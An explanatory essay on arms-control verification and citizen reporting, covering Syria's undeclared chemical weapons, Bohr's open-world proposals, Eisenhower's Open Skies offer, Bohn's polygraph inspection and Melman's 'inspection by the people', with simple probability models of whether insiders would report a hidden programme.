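# Inspection by the people: citizen reporting and societal verification of arms treaties, from the Cold War to AI

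## Checking an arms treaty and where citizens come in

Arms treaties limit or abolish weapons, and the states that sign them want to know whether the others are complying. Inspectors can check fairly reliably what a government has declared, such as the number of missiles at a base or the amount of plutonium in a store. But the most important violations would happen at undeclared sites, where inspectors don't know where to look or whether there is anything to find. Since the 1940s, scientists, lawyers and peace researchers have proposed relying on people who know about such violations to report them to an international body. These could include anyone who helps build or guard a hidden weapon. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, called his version "inspection by the people" in 1958. The physicist Joseph Rotblat introduced the broader term "societal verification" in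 1992.

Syria is a recent example of the gap. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. In May 2026 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, found munitions in Syria that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared. They included rockets of the same type as those used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The inspectors worked with the country's interim authorities, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026), and found the weapons only after the government that had kept them was gone. By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys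 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

### How states check a treaty

Monitoring is the gathering of facts about whether a state is keeping a treaty, and verification is the judgement, from all the available evidence, of whether it has complied, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, treats monitoring as a technical process and verification as a political one. For example, a satellite photograph of a new building is part of monitoring, but whether the building breaks the treaty depends on exactly what the text forbids, what other evidence there is, and how much risk the other parties will accept. Governments keep that decision for themselves, so citizens can contribute to monitoring by reporting a violation but cannot decide, however sure they are, whether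 a state has complied.

Most of the facts used to check a treaty come from three kinds of source. The first is a declaration, a state's own account of what it has and where. New START, which expired in 2026, was the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Under it, the two governments regularly exchanged data on the type, number and location of their missiles and bombers. Everything else builds on declarations, because they give inspectors something to compare with what they find.

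On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside the country. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck leaving the gate, looking for a type of missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had banned (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Most inspections are shorter and take place at listed sites.

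National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods for watching another state. They work best when the other side cooperates a little. Under the START I treaty of 1991, each party had to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count what was inside. Such arrangements appear mostly in bilateral treaties. In the Uppsala database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, which covers 33 treaties, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means are in bilateral ones.

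Some treaties also allow a challenge inspection, in which one party demands to visit a place where it suspects a violation. These inspections are meant to cover undeclared sites, but states have seldom used them, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London verification centre VERTIC. Requesting one means openly accusing another country, which is awkward if that country has powerful friends. The accuser must also specify a location. A citizen's report might help a good deal here, since even a brief one can tell inspectors which building to ask for.

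### What a state has not declared

Specialists ask whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items are where the state says they are, and whether it is complete, meaning that nothing is missing from the list. Until Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, concentrated in practice on correctness. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 to that discovery. States that accept the protocol report more of their nuclear activity and admit inspectors to more places.

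The completeness of a declaration is harder to check. In 2005 an American committee of scientists and arms control specialists concluded that inspectors could verify declared nuclear stocks at declared sites with high confidence, and that clandestine stocks and production posed the largest challenge. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gives mostly physical reasons. Warheads are small, and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them. Detectors pick up their radiation only within about 100 metres, or less if there is shielding. A cheating government would choose an ordinary warehouse on an industrial estate, with few staff and a cover story, rather than a bunker with guard towers, and it could move the weapons in commercial vans without an escort.

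Making new bomb material is harder to hide, though how much harder depends on the method. A reactor that could produce plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off as much heat as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites would detect it. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for the same number of bombs needs around 10,000 square metres of floor space and no more electricity than many large commercial buildings.

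The committee thought the surest way to find a secret store was a leak from someone who knew about it. It also pointed out that human sources should help more in detecting secret production than secret storage, because production takes more people. A few trusted people could look after a finished stockpile, whereas South Africa's covert programme, which built six bombs in the 1980s, reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life and never more than 300 at once.

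In a toy calculation, if each person who knows has a one in a hundred chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is about 95 per cent with 300 people and just under 10 per cent with ten. The independence is doubtful because colleagues share fears and loyalties, and a government would pick its ten more carefully than its 300. Citizens may therefore struggle to cover what satellites miss, since the small, quiet store that gives satellites least to detect also has the fewest possible witnesses. But as the National Academies note, a government can never be sure that everyone it has chosen will stay loyal, and the doubt may deter it from trying.

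### Missed violations and false alarms

Any method of checking can miss a real violation or raise an alarm about a state that has done nothing wrong. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

The National Academies give the example of a state that holds 100 tons of bomb material. Inspectors use old production records to estimate the stock to within 2 tons either way with 95 per cent confidence, and they raise the alarm only if the state declares an amount more than 2 tons below their estimate. If the state leaves 0.4 tons out of its declaration, it will escape detection 94 per cent of the time. If the material is plutonium, 0.4 tons is fifty times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists as a "significant quantity", the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

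If the inspectors' errors follow a bell curve, the same assumptions imply that an honest state declaring all 100 tons will set off a false alarm about one time in forty. Inspectors could instead raise the alarm at a gap of 1 ton, but they would then falsely accuse the honest state about one time in six and still miss the state hiding 0.4 tons about 72 per cent of the time. Past a certain point, a stricter threshold mostly produces disputes with honest states, and inspectors need a different kind of evidence.

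The committee used this kind of reasoning to judge that Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons without being detected through the accounts. For Britain, France and China the figure was one or two dozen, and for India, Israel and Pakistan one or two at most. These 2005 estimates leave out intelligence and informants, which would raise the chance of detection. But some uncertainty remains even when a state is very cooperative. When South Africa opened its records, sites and staff to the IAEA in 1993, the agency could confirm the country's stock of highly enriched uranium only to within 25 kilograms, which is one significant quantity.

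False alarms also do damage, because somebody has to investigate each one and an accusation is hard to take back. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after each side had accused the other of cheating, that the parties tend to harden their positions once such disputes become public. Reports from citizens can be wrong too. A worker may misunderstand what a machine is for, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects some governments to fear that their domestic opponents would exaggerate or invent violations.

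Nobody in the field expects verification to catch every violation, so the practical question is how many misses a treaty can tolerate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. This standard is easier to meet when the treaty's limit is high. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and twenty extra warheads would pose little threat to a rival with 1,550 of its own.

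The test gets stricter as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues compare a hidden tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads with a hidden tenth of an arsenal of 100, and add that once all nuclear weapons are gone, even one or two could have strategic consequences. Other states would then have no arsenal to respond with. *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, nevertheless keeps the older standard for a total ban, as more realistic than high confidence that every weapon is gone. That standard is hard to define under a ban. A 1998 paper on abolition for Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists discuss disarmament, acknowledges that nobody can say whether one hidden weapon or a hundred would be a "significant" violation, or whether a day's warning or a year's would be "timely". An earlier study for the Stimson Center (1997)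 concluded that no system of checks could confirm absolute compliance with abolition, and that states would have to make a political judgement about the remaining risk.

UNIDIR and VERTIC, however, hold that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, and say this encouraged the INF negotiators to ban all missiles of the relevant range instead of allowing a few. A ban makes evidence easier to interpret, since a single missile proves a violation, but it is harder to show that no such missile exists anywhere, and the consequences of being wrong are more serious. The easier interpretation matters a good deal for citizen reporting. A worker who sees one warhead under a ceiling of 1,550 can't tell whether it exceeds the limit, but under a ban the same worker knows enough to report it. This is probably one reason citizen reporting has appealed most to people who wanted to abolish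 weapons altogether.

### The ways citizens can take part

"Citizen participation" covers some very different activities, and what people can report depends largely on whether they are insiders or outsiders. Insiders work in or near a prohibited programme and can know of it directly. Outsiders include neighbours, lorry drivers and amateurs who study satellite photographs. They are far more numerous, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects most public reports to come from population centres, while the sites of most interest may be remote. It also doubts that the public will notice signs that only an expert would find odd.

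The law can protect people who choose to report violations, or it can make reporting a duty even for those who would rather keep quiet. The National Academies outline a version in which each state would make it illegal to take part in a forbidden programme, require individuals to report violations to a designated international commission, and guarantee them immunity when they do. People who report a foreign country's secret factory from their own country face little risk, but those who report on their own state are passing its secrets to outsiders, which national law may well treat as espionage or treason.

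The Nuclear Threat Initiative also distinguishes observation from mobilisation. Observation uses information that people already produce for their own purposes. For example, an analyst might notice that a group of nuclear engineers has stopped publishing. Mobilisation asks people to produce new information for the treaty, for instance by watching an enrichment plant and reporting on its activity. Either can happen with or without the consent of the government concerned. The organisation thinks mobilisation with consent would give the highest confidence, but it would need a great deal of trust between the parties and is probably feasible only in the long run. The organisation wanted societal verification, as it defined the term, not to depend on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

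The original proposals for inspection by the people usually relied on insiders who would report on their own state, often under a legal duty, to an international inspectorate that promised to protect them. No major arms treaty has relied on such a scheme. Inspectors do sometimes question insiders, as they did in South Africa, but the government there had already given up its bombs and agreed to the interviews.

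## Proposals for an open world and open skies, 1944–1960

Some of the scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs wanted every government to commit in advance to the kind of openness that South Africa chose in 1993. They thought inspectors could not check a treaty on atomic weapons while states kept their laboratories, factories and military plans secret, so states had to reduce this secrecy before a treaty or along with it. Their argument bears on citizen reporting because a worker's report also gets information out of a secretive state.

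### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England about the American and British bomb project. He soon concluded that the bomb would lead to a secret arms race unless the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, discussed its control before it was finished. He made this argument to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. He later published long extracts from his memoranda in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

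In the memorandum he gave Roosevelt, Bohr claimed that no customary form of control would be enough. To prevent a competition prepared in secret, states would have to share information and be open about their industry, "including military preparations". He admitted that such concessions would hardly be conceivable unless every partner was guaranteed common security in return. He also wanted no country to be excluded from the industrial uses of atomic energy.

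Bohr's second memorandum, from March 1945, was more concrete. It proposed that everyone have full access to scientific discoveries and that every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls. Bohr was fairly optimistic that control would work as long as the right of supervision was guaranteed, because making bomb material took such distinctive efforts. The compact centrifuge plants of later decades weakened that argument.

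J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet government. That was why Bohr wanted to consult the Soviets while they were still allies and offer them full cooperation in science. He warned in 1945 that the same offer would look like coercion if the Americans waited until the bomb was ready.

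Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt had seemed friendly, but in September 1944 the two men agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. After the war, United Nations negotiations on controlling atomic energy became deadlocked.

Bohr responded by changing the order of his proposal. In 1944 openness had been part of a bargain about control. In a 1948 memorandum for the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, he suggested that the United States offer mutual openness at once, so that a bargain might become possible later. He thought the offer would do good even if the Soviet Union refused, because a refusal would amount to admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. Washington did not take this up either, and in June 1950 he made his case in a public letter. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own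 atomic bomb, and the Korean War began sixteen days after the date on the letter.

Bohr's scheme put the obligation on governments, which would open their countries to one another. It included no duty for citizens to report anything.

### Szilard's reliance on scientists

Many officials thought inspection on the necessary scale would be intolerable. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told senators that inspectors would have to go "into every man's house" and pry into everyone's business throughout the world. But the chemist Harold Urey, who testified after him, thought international inspection could be made effective. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal prepared for the American government, expressed doubt that an agency with only police-like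 powers could cope. It recommended an international body that would develop atomic energy itself as well as inspect.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, had more faith in inspection because he hoped scientists would help the inspectors. His essay "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" appeared in 1946 in *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback by leading atomic scientists that sold 100,000 copies. A Princeton workshop report, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), credits the essay with the idea that civil society could and should help to monitor nuclear treaties. This approach partly answers Groves's objection, because people who work in a factory already have access to it.

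The approach depends on those people putting an international agreement above the orders of their own government. Szilard (1945) had discussed that condition in an address at the University of Chicago a few weeks after the war. He believed that only a world government could bring permanent peace, and that it could not work until people had shifted some of their loyalty to it. He thought that passing laws would not produce the shift, and he doubted that education alone would. It would take institutions that affected the lives and careers of at least "the more highly educated strata of society". In the meantime, he thought, the great powers needed an arrangement that would keep the peace for twenty or thirty years.

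The address doesn't mention reporting, but it helps to explain why Szilard looked to scientists first. They were educated, their profession was international, and a secret bomb programme needed them. Szilard put the chance of reaching world government without another terrible war at about ten per cent, and said that because the odds were so poor, people should be indulgent towards one another's proposals.

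The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) calls Szilard's plan for monitoring by a supranational group of scientists naive, given Soviet history and events in Iran and North Korea. It adds that none of the contributors to *One World or None* foresaw a world divided between two hostile blocs. This is a serious problem for Szilard's plan in particular. A scientist might find it fairly easy to feel loyal to humanity when several wary powers are watching one another, but in a two-sided conflict any report to an international body looks like help for the enemy.

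Szilard still held to the idea during the Cold War. In *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for a Pugwash meeting in Vermont, he argued that inspection seemed almost impossible only because people imagined a foolproof treaty that spelled out every measure in advance. He wanted governments to treat reporting secret violations as a patriotic duty, especially for scientists and engineers. He included a similar idea in his satirical story *The Voice of the Dolphins*.

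### The Open Skies offer of 1955

President Dwight Eisenhower made a much narrower offer to the Soviet leaders at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. The two countries would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. American officials had previously suggested aerial inspection to check limits on weapons. Eisenhower's purpose was to guard against surprise attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), a detailed account written from an openly American point of view. If each side could see that the other was not preparing to strike, both might feel safe enough to disarm.

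The Soviet government also worried about surprise attack, and in May it had proposed stationing observers at railway junctions, ports, main roads and airfields to guard against it. But it didn't want the flights. Eisenhower later said that the party leader Nikita Khrushchev had told him privately at Geneva that the plan was an espionage plot. The first public objections were milder. Premier Nikolai Bulganin said in August that both countries were so large that they could hide anything they liked from the air, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other states. The Americans responded to the second objection by adding overseas bases to the plan. By the winter Soviet representatives were complaining that the flights would identify targets for the American air force, and that the United States wanted control without disarmament.

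The magazine's explanation was that the bargain was unequal. Anyone who hired a private aeroplane could photograph 99 per cent of American territory without much risk, and the magazine assumed that Soviet agents already had. American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy, so the exchange would have newly opened most of that country but perhaps only 1 per cent of the United States. The magazine also suspected that the Soviet leaders did not want their labour camps photographed.

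Secrecy was thus a military asset that the Soviet Union had and the United States mostly lacked, and Moscow demanded a lot in return for giving it up. It wanted each side to limit its forces to 1.5 million men. That ceiling was within the range that Washington had proposed in 1952, apparently believing that the Soviets would never agree. When they did agree, in May 1955, the Americans realised that they would have to abandon or greatly reduce their overseas bases, and shelved the proposal. In 1956 they offered a ceiling of 2.5 million instead. By that summer the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko was saying that the flights had nothing to do with disarmament.

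The episode is also a partial test of Bohr's argument that an offer of openness would put moral pressure on whoever refused it. Eisenhower made his offer in person and with enormous publicity, but the pressure never built up. Britain and France had to show their voters progress on actual disarmament, and the French delegate, Jules Moch, said publicly that aerial photography was sometimes of little value and would miss well-camouflaged rocket launchers. According to the magazine, the United States seemed at times to be under as much pressure as the Soviet Union in the 1955 UN debate. Bohr had a much wider exchange in mind, so the episode doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that a government loses little by refusing an offer when it can plausibly say that the offer favours the other side.

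The United States had begun secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956, although the magazine believed that reconnaissance aircraft could not get far into Soviet airspace without being shot down. The U-2 flew too high for Soviet defences until a missile hit one in May 1960. Satellites followed soon afterwards, so Washington had less need to bargain for permission.

### Teller's principle and the treaty of 1992

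Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, also wanted less secrecy, though his politics were very different from Bohr's. His essay "The Feasibility of Arms Control and the Principle of Openness" appeared in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus* that helped establish the field. Teller distrusted bans that nobody could police. He opposed a nuclear test ban partly because he thought the Soviet Union could test underground without being caught, whereas an American government could hardly keep such a secret. On this view, openness had to come first, because an arms limit between an open state and a closed one would bind only the open one. He also thought that American secrecy did little to hold back Soviet scientists, who could make the same discoveries themselves.

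The engineer Jerome Wiesner, who disagreed with Teller on many issues, lent this some support in his foreword to the same issue. Journals, newspaper columns and even the Congressional Record carried a large flow of American military information, much of it officially secret, and Wiesner thought it impossible to stop. If he was right, the United States would have given up fairly little by formally abandoning secrecy, which gave Soviet officials a reason to be suspicious when Americans recommended openness.

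President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in 1992. It came into force in 2002. Each party accepts a quota of unarmed observation flights over its whole territory at short notice, and any party can obtain copies of the pictures. The cameras are limited to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The parties had flown more than 1,500 missions by the time the United States withdrew in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get assurances that the remaining members would not pass their pictures to the United States.

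The thirty-two remaining states can still fly over one another, but no longer over either of the two countries for which Eisenhower designed the idea. Even at the treaty's height, only governments received the pictures, and they did not publish them.

### Whether reporting needs an open society

Openness and citizen reporting partly serve the same purpose. A worker in a state as open as Bohr wanted would have little to reveal, because inspectors could already see the factory. If a state controls all contact with foreigners, a worker may know a great deal but have no safe way to tell anyone. Reporting is probably most useful between these extremes, where a government has accepted a treaty and lets people contact the inspectorate but may still be hiding something.

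Citizen reporting requires much less openness than an open world would, but more than the Soviet Union allowed in the 1950s. People have to know what a treaty forbids before they can report a violation, and Soviet citizens could not easily read even the proposals. Bohr's letter first appeared in Russian in October 1985, in a physics journal, with an introduction by Suvorov (1985), *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

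Information sometimes escapes from closed states. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret centrifuge plant at Natanz, which somewhat weakens the Federation of American Scientists' use of Iran as evidence against Szilard. However, the group was based in Iraq, out of the Iranian government's reach. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of nuclear experts, wrote in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* that there is credible evidence that a foreign government had supplied the information. The case shows that exiles can expose a hidden plant, but it provides little evidence about whether workers inside a closed country would report one.

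Better evidence that insiders can help to open a closed society comes from the Soviet Union's last years. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel recounts how the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov began several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that exposed Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny. In 1986, for example, American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. But Velikhov was Mikhail Gorbachev's leading adviser on nuclear arms control, and Gorbachev wanted greater openness. An engineer who had approached foreigners without permission would have been in a very different position.

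Citizen reporting may need some official tolerance to begin, and could then make a state more open than its leaders had intended. A government that foresees this has a reason not to allow it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials observes that states like to pass on information about countries they distrust, but are much less willing to empower people who might report on their own conduct. It also argues that scientists' loyalty to the wider world "cannot be realized selectively". In its view, scientists in other countries will report on weapons programmes only when their colleagues in the nuclear-armed states stop working on such weapons. A reporting duty would therefore have to apply to everyone. In 1955 it would still have faced the problem that defeated Open Skies, because under equal rules the more secretive state would have given up more.

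## Bohn and Melman propose inspection by the people, 1956–1958

After the Soviet leaders rejected Eisenhower's proposed inspection flights, two Americans worked out in some detail how inspectors could learn about hidden weapons from people who knew of them. Lewis Bohn, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the American air force, wanted inspectors to choose people and question them, while Seymour Melman wanted everyone to have a duty to report what they knew. According to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), a law journal article reassessing the idea, the two worked independently. Both meant their proposals to supplement physical inspection rather than replace it.

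### Bohn's non-physical inspection

Bohn described his idea in an unpublished memorandum dated 12 January 1956. He first called it "psychological inspection" and later "knowledge detection". Writers on arms control called all such methods "non-physical inspection". The abstract of RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960), a later version, describes the central idea as looking for violations in people instead of places. The physicist Bernard Feld, who surveyed inspection methods for *Daedalus* in 1960, knew of no earlier systematic appraisal.

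*An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a study for the Pentagon, describes how the scheme would work. A treaty would give inspectors access to scientists, officers and politicians who would normally learn of troop movements, new weapons or nuclear tests through their jobs. Inspectors could identify most of these people from their positions and would regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random. If the answers suggested a violation, the inspectors would ask to visit the suspected site. The scheme would therefore need fewer visits to Soviet territory, which was attractive because Moscow had never accepted as many as Washington wanted.

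The scheme relied on knowledge being harder to hide than objects. A government can move a missile to another shed overnight, but the people who moved it still know it exists. Orlansky points out that a sensor responds only to signals above a certain strength, and only where somebody has installed it, whereas knowledge "is not bound by time or place". An official might know about a nuclear test too small or too remote for instruments to detect, a new kind of weapon that inspectors had not thought to look for, or a plan that had left no physical trace. Bohn (1963) applied his approach to a test ban in *Whose Nuclear Test*.

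Feld thought such methods were worth studying because physical inspection coped badly with research that could suddenly produce a new weapon and with bombs that a state might hide before a treaty began. People who seemed reliable had told him that the Soviet Union could keep back enough material for between fifty and five hundred large thermonuclear bombs, with little chance of later detection.

Officials who were hiding something would presumably lie, so Bohn suggested using lie detectors (polygraphs). These record breathing, heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the record whether the person is lying, which is difficult because truthful people can also be frightened, angry or ashamed. Bohn recognised that nobody knew how accurate the method was, and he wanted a full research programme. Orlansky found that American defence agencies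 had carried out about 200,000 polygraph examinations in ten years without collecting the data to show how well they worked.

Arms inspectors might still manage with a fairly inaccurate test. As Orlansky notes, a criminal investigator has to decide whether one person is guilty, while arms inspectors would only want leads and could wait until several people reacted to the same question. How much this helps depends on how many of the people questioned know of a violation. In 1941 the psychologist Dael Wolfle predicted that highly competent examiners would be right about 80 per cent of the time. If inspectors used a test that accurate on 100 truthful officials, about 20 would appear to be lying. If 5 of the 100 knew of a violation and denied it, the number would rise only to about 23, which could easily be chance. If 50 knew and denied it, the number would rise to about 50, which would be hard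 to miss.

A government could therefore protect itself by telling very few of the people inspectors were likely to question. Orlansky also wondered whether the test would work on people from different cultures, or on leaders who believed they were misleading foreigners for their country's good. Under American law, no one could be forced to take a polygraph test. Feld suggested studying drugs and hypnosis as well, but warned that constitutional limits and civilised conduct would restrict their use. The Soviet government also seemed unlikely to agree to such methods. In connection with the 1960 trial of the U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers, a senior Soviet judge called lie detectors and brainwashing "loathesome to our legal ideals".

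### The gaps Melman found in physical inspection

Melman began by asking what inspectors could find without anyone's help. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) combined eighteen papers by specialists with his own General Report. He assumed a treaty that banned the production of all major weapons and let inspectors go anywhere, and he took the United States as the country to inspect. He considered a violation in which a country secretly produced 200 to 400 large missiles in about two years. He thought these could devastate any of the world's larger countries, even if only half the missiles reached their targets.

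Physical inspection was effective against some parts of such a programme. Instruments within 300 miles could pick up all but the smallest nuclear tests, and a radar network could detect long-range missile tests. The gyroscopes that guided these missiles needed components accurate to millionths of an inch, which only a few factories could make.

Other parts were much harder to detect. Walter Levison, who wrote the paper on aerial inspection, compared finding an underground launching site to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet. He expected aerial inspection to be almost worthless once intercontinental missiles were in service, so Eisenhower's flights might soon have lost much of their value even if Moscow had accepted them. Auditors would also struggle to find the money. One contributor estimated that the American government could readily hide up to $100 million in its budget, and Melman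 thought a state could feasibly conceal the $400 to $800 million that the missiles would cost. As for materials, a well-equipped radio shop sold the components for the guidance electronics, and a rocket could burn petrol with liquid oxygen.

Hidden stockpiles were even harder to detect. Two of the contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tested a detection method at a factory in the American Midwest. They measured how the factory's output varied with inputs such as water and electricity. Inspectors could then apply the same approach to a weapons plant, using old records of its inputs to estimate how much it had made. The errors were probably too large for this purpose. The method would also miss hidden stockpiling if a factory had always set aside a steady share of its products. Melman concluded that the problem remained "substantially unsolved" and suggested that early treaties might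 have to let states keep some hidden weapons if they registered them.

His estimates for the main types of inspection in the United States total about 15,000 to 31,000 field staff, not counting administrators or the teams that would inspect other places by sampling. Even that many inspectors would spend most of their time at factories they already knew about.

### The remedy, step by step

These gaps existed largely because a secret programme could change its fuel, its components or its hiding place. It could not operate without people, however, and Melman based his remedy on this dependence.

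The treaty would make reporting violations "a duty, an explicit obligation" for the citizens of every participating country. Bohn later suggested making it a crime not to report. Citizens would have to hear about this duty from someone other than their own government, so the treaty would also guarantee the inspectorate some radio and television time and newspaper space. The inspectorate would tell them that the treaty protected mankind from mutual extermination and that violating it was a crime against humanity.

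The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, writing in *Daedalus*, put more weight on what national leaders told their own people. Pool argued that if Khrushchev regularly lectured Soviet citizens on their duty to cooperate with inspectors, some officials and technicians would believe him even if he didn't mean it. A government whose secret orders contradicted its public statements would be less able to rely on its own staff.

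The inspectorate would also publish the signs of a violation. Some were technical, such as machining parts to very fine tolerances or building missile frames to withstand extreme heat. A layman might notice others, such as a college workshop making military components, or certain kinds of accident. The technical signs were clearest for gyroscopes and missile frames, which inspectors could already watch fairly well. They would help least with electronics, where inspectors most needed help, because a worker who wired together standard parts would have little more to go on than an inspector. Reports would probably add most in the final stages, when people had to assemble, move and hide a missile. Anyone who helped to assemble the American army's Redstone, which was 63 feet long, would know it was a missile.

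People would send their reports by ordinary post to a public address in the capital. To check that reports were getting through, the inspectorate would constantly have trial letters and parcels posted to itself from all over the country, in envelopes that would reveal tampering. If any arrived opened or failed to arrive, the inspectorate would know that somebody was interfering. Bohn proposed telephone offices where people could report anonymously, but Portnoy preferred the post because it intruded less on national sovereignty.

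Trial letters would work well against general censorship. If a government opened one in every hundred letters to the inspectorate, and inspectors could always tell from the envelope, 500 trial letters would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing the censorship. They would work less well against a government that opened only letters posted near its secret factory, because inspectors who didn't know where the factory was could not deliberately post trial letters there.

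The inspectorate would automatically protect anyone who reported. Melman mentioned temporary security near home and help with moving to another country, and thought that courts outside the national systems might have to try violators. He left the details to lawyers. Protection is probably the weakest part of the design. Portnoy found it difficult to imagine how anyone could protect an informer's right to travel if a hostile government opposed it, and he expected some people to keep quiet for fear of informal punishment or ostracism. But he added that evidence of a government suppressing reports would itself point to a violation.

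Finally, inspectors had to be able to follow up reports. Melman wanted them to have unrestricted access to places and people. This access was also the main protection against false reports, including any that a government sent in to distract inspectors from a true one. Portnoy thought an international body could handle the number of reports, and cited the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the governments concerned for comment. But the Commission could often reject an application from the documents alone, whereas inspectors might have to visit a factory to check a report, and get there before anyone moved the missiles.

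### How much labour a secret missile programme needs

Melman estimated the labour from the price of a missile. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to produce in quantity, and an hour of labour cost about $5 including overheads:

- $2,000,000 ÷ $5 an hour = 400,000 hours for each missile
- 400,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 200 man-years for each missile
- 200 man-years × 200 to 400 missiles = 40,000 to 80,000 man-years

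The $2 million left out the warhead, research and development, and factory construction, so the whole programme would have needed more labour than this. Intermediate-range missiles cost about half as much, and the same number would have needed half the labour.

The estimate is a good measure of how hard it would be to build the missiles secretly, but a poor count of possible witnesses. Over the two years that Melman allowed, 40,000 man-years would keep 20,000 people busy full time. His method also treats the whole price as labour, so the total includes people who produced raw materials, ordinary components and electric power, most of whom would not know where their products went. And the estimate applies only to new production, not to a stockpile hidden before the treaty, which would need far fewer people.

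### Whether one defector is enough

Because a secret programme needed so many people, Melman argued, "defection by even one man" would reveal it. He didn't put this in mathematical form, but it is easy to do. Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and that each has an independent probability *p* of reporting it. All of them then stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

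1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 40,000 people know of a violation and each has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 98 per cent. The idea is attractive because it can work even if almost everyone would keep the secret.

The most serious risk is that people don't decide independently. Melman recognised that a government might draw on strong ideological commitment, as two historical cases in his book suggested, or might terrorise its population into silence. Pool thought no inspection scheme was likely to succeed against a people united in deceiving the inspectors. Let *q* be the chance that loyalty or terror silences everyone at once. The chance of at least one report then becomes

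(1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The chance of a report can never exceed 1 − *q*, however many people know. If *q* is 30 per cent, 40,000 people give a 69 per cent chance of a report, and doubling their number raises it only to 70 per cent. Reducing *q* to 10 per cent would raise the chance to 88 per cent with the original 40,000. So in a large programme, the broadcasts and the promise of protection would matter more than the number of workers, provided they made it less likely that everyone would stay silent together.

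A high *q* also makes silence less reassuring. Suppose other states think there is a one in five chance that a government is cheating, and then hear nothing from its 40,000 workers. If those workers decided independently, the silence would lower the other states' estimate to about half of one per cent. With *q* at 30 per cent, the estimate would fall only to about 7 per cent.

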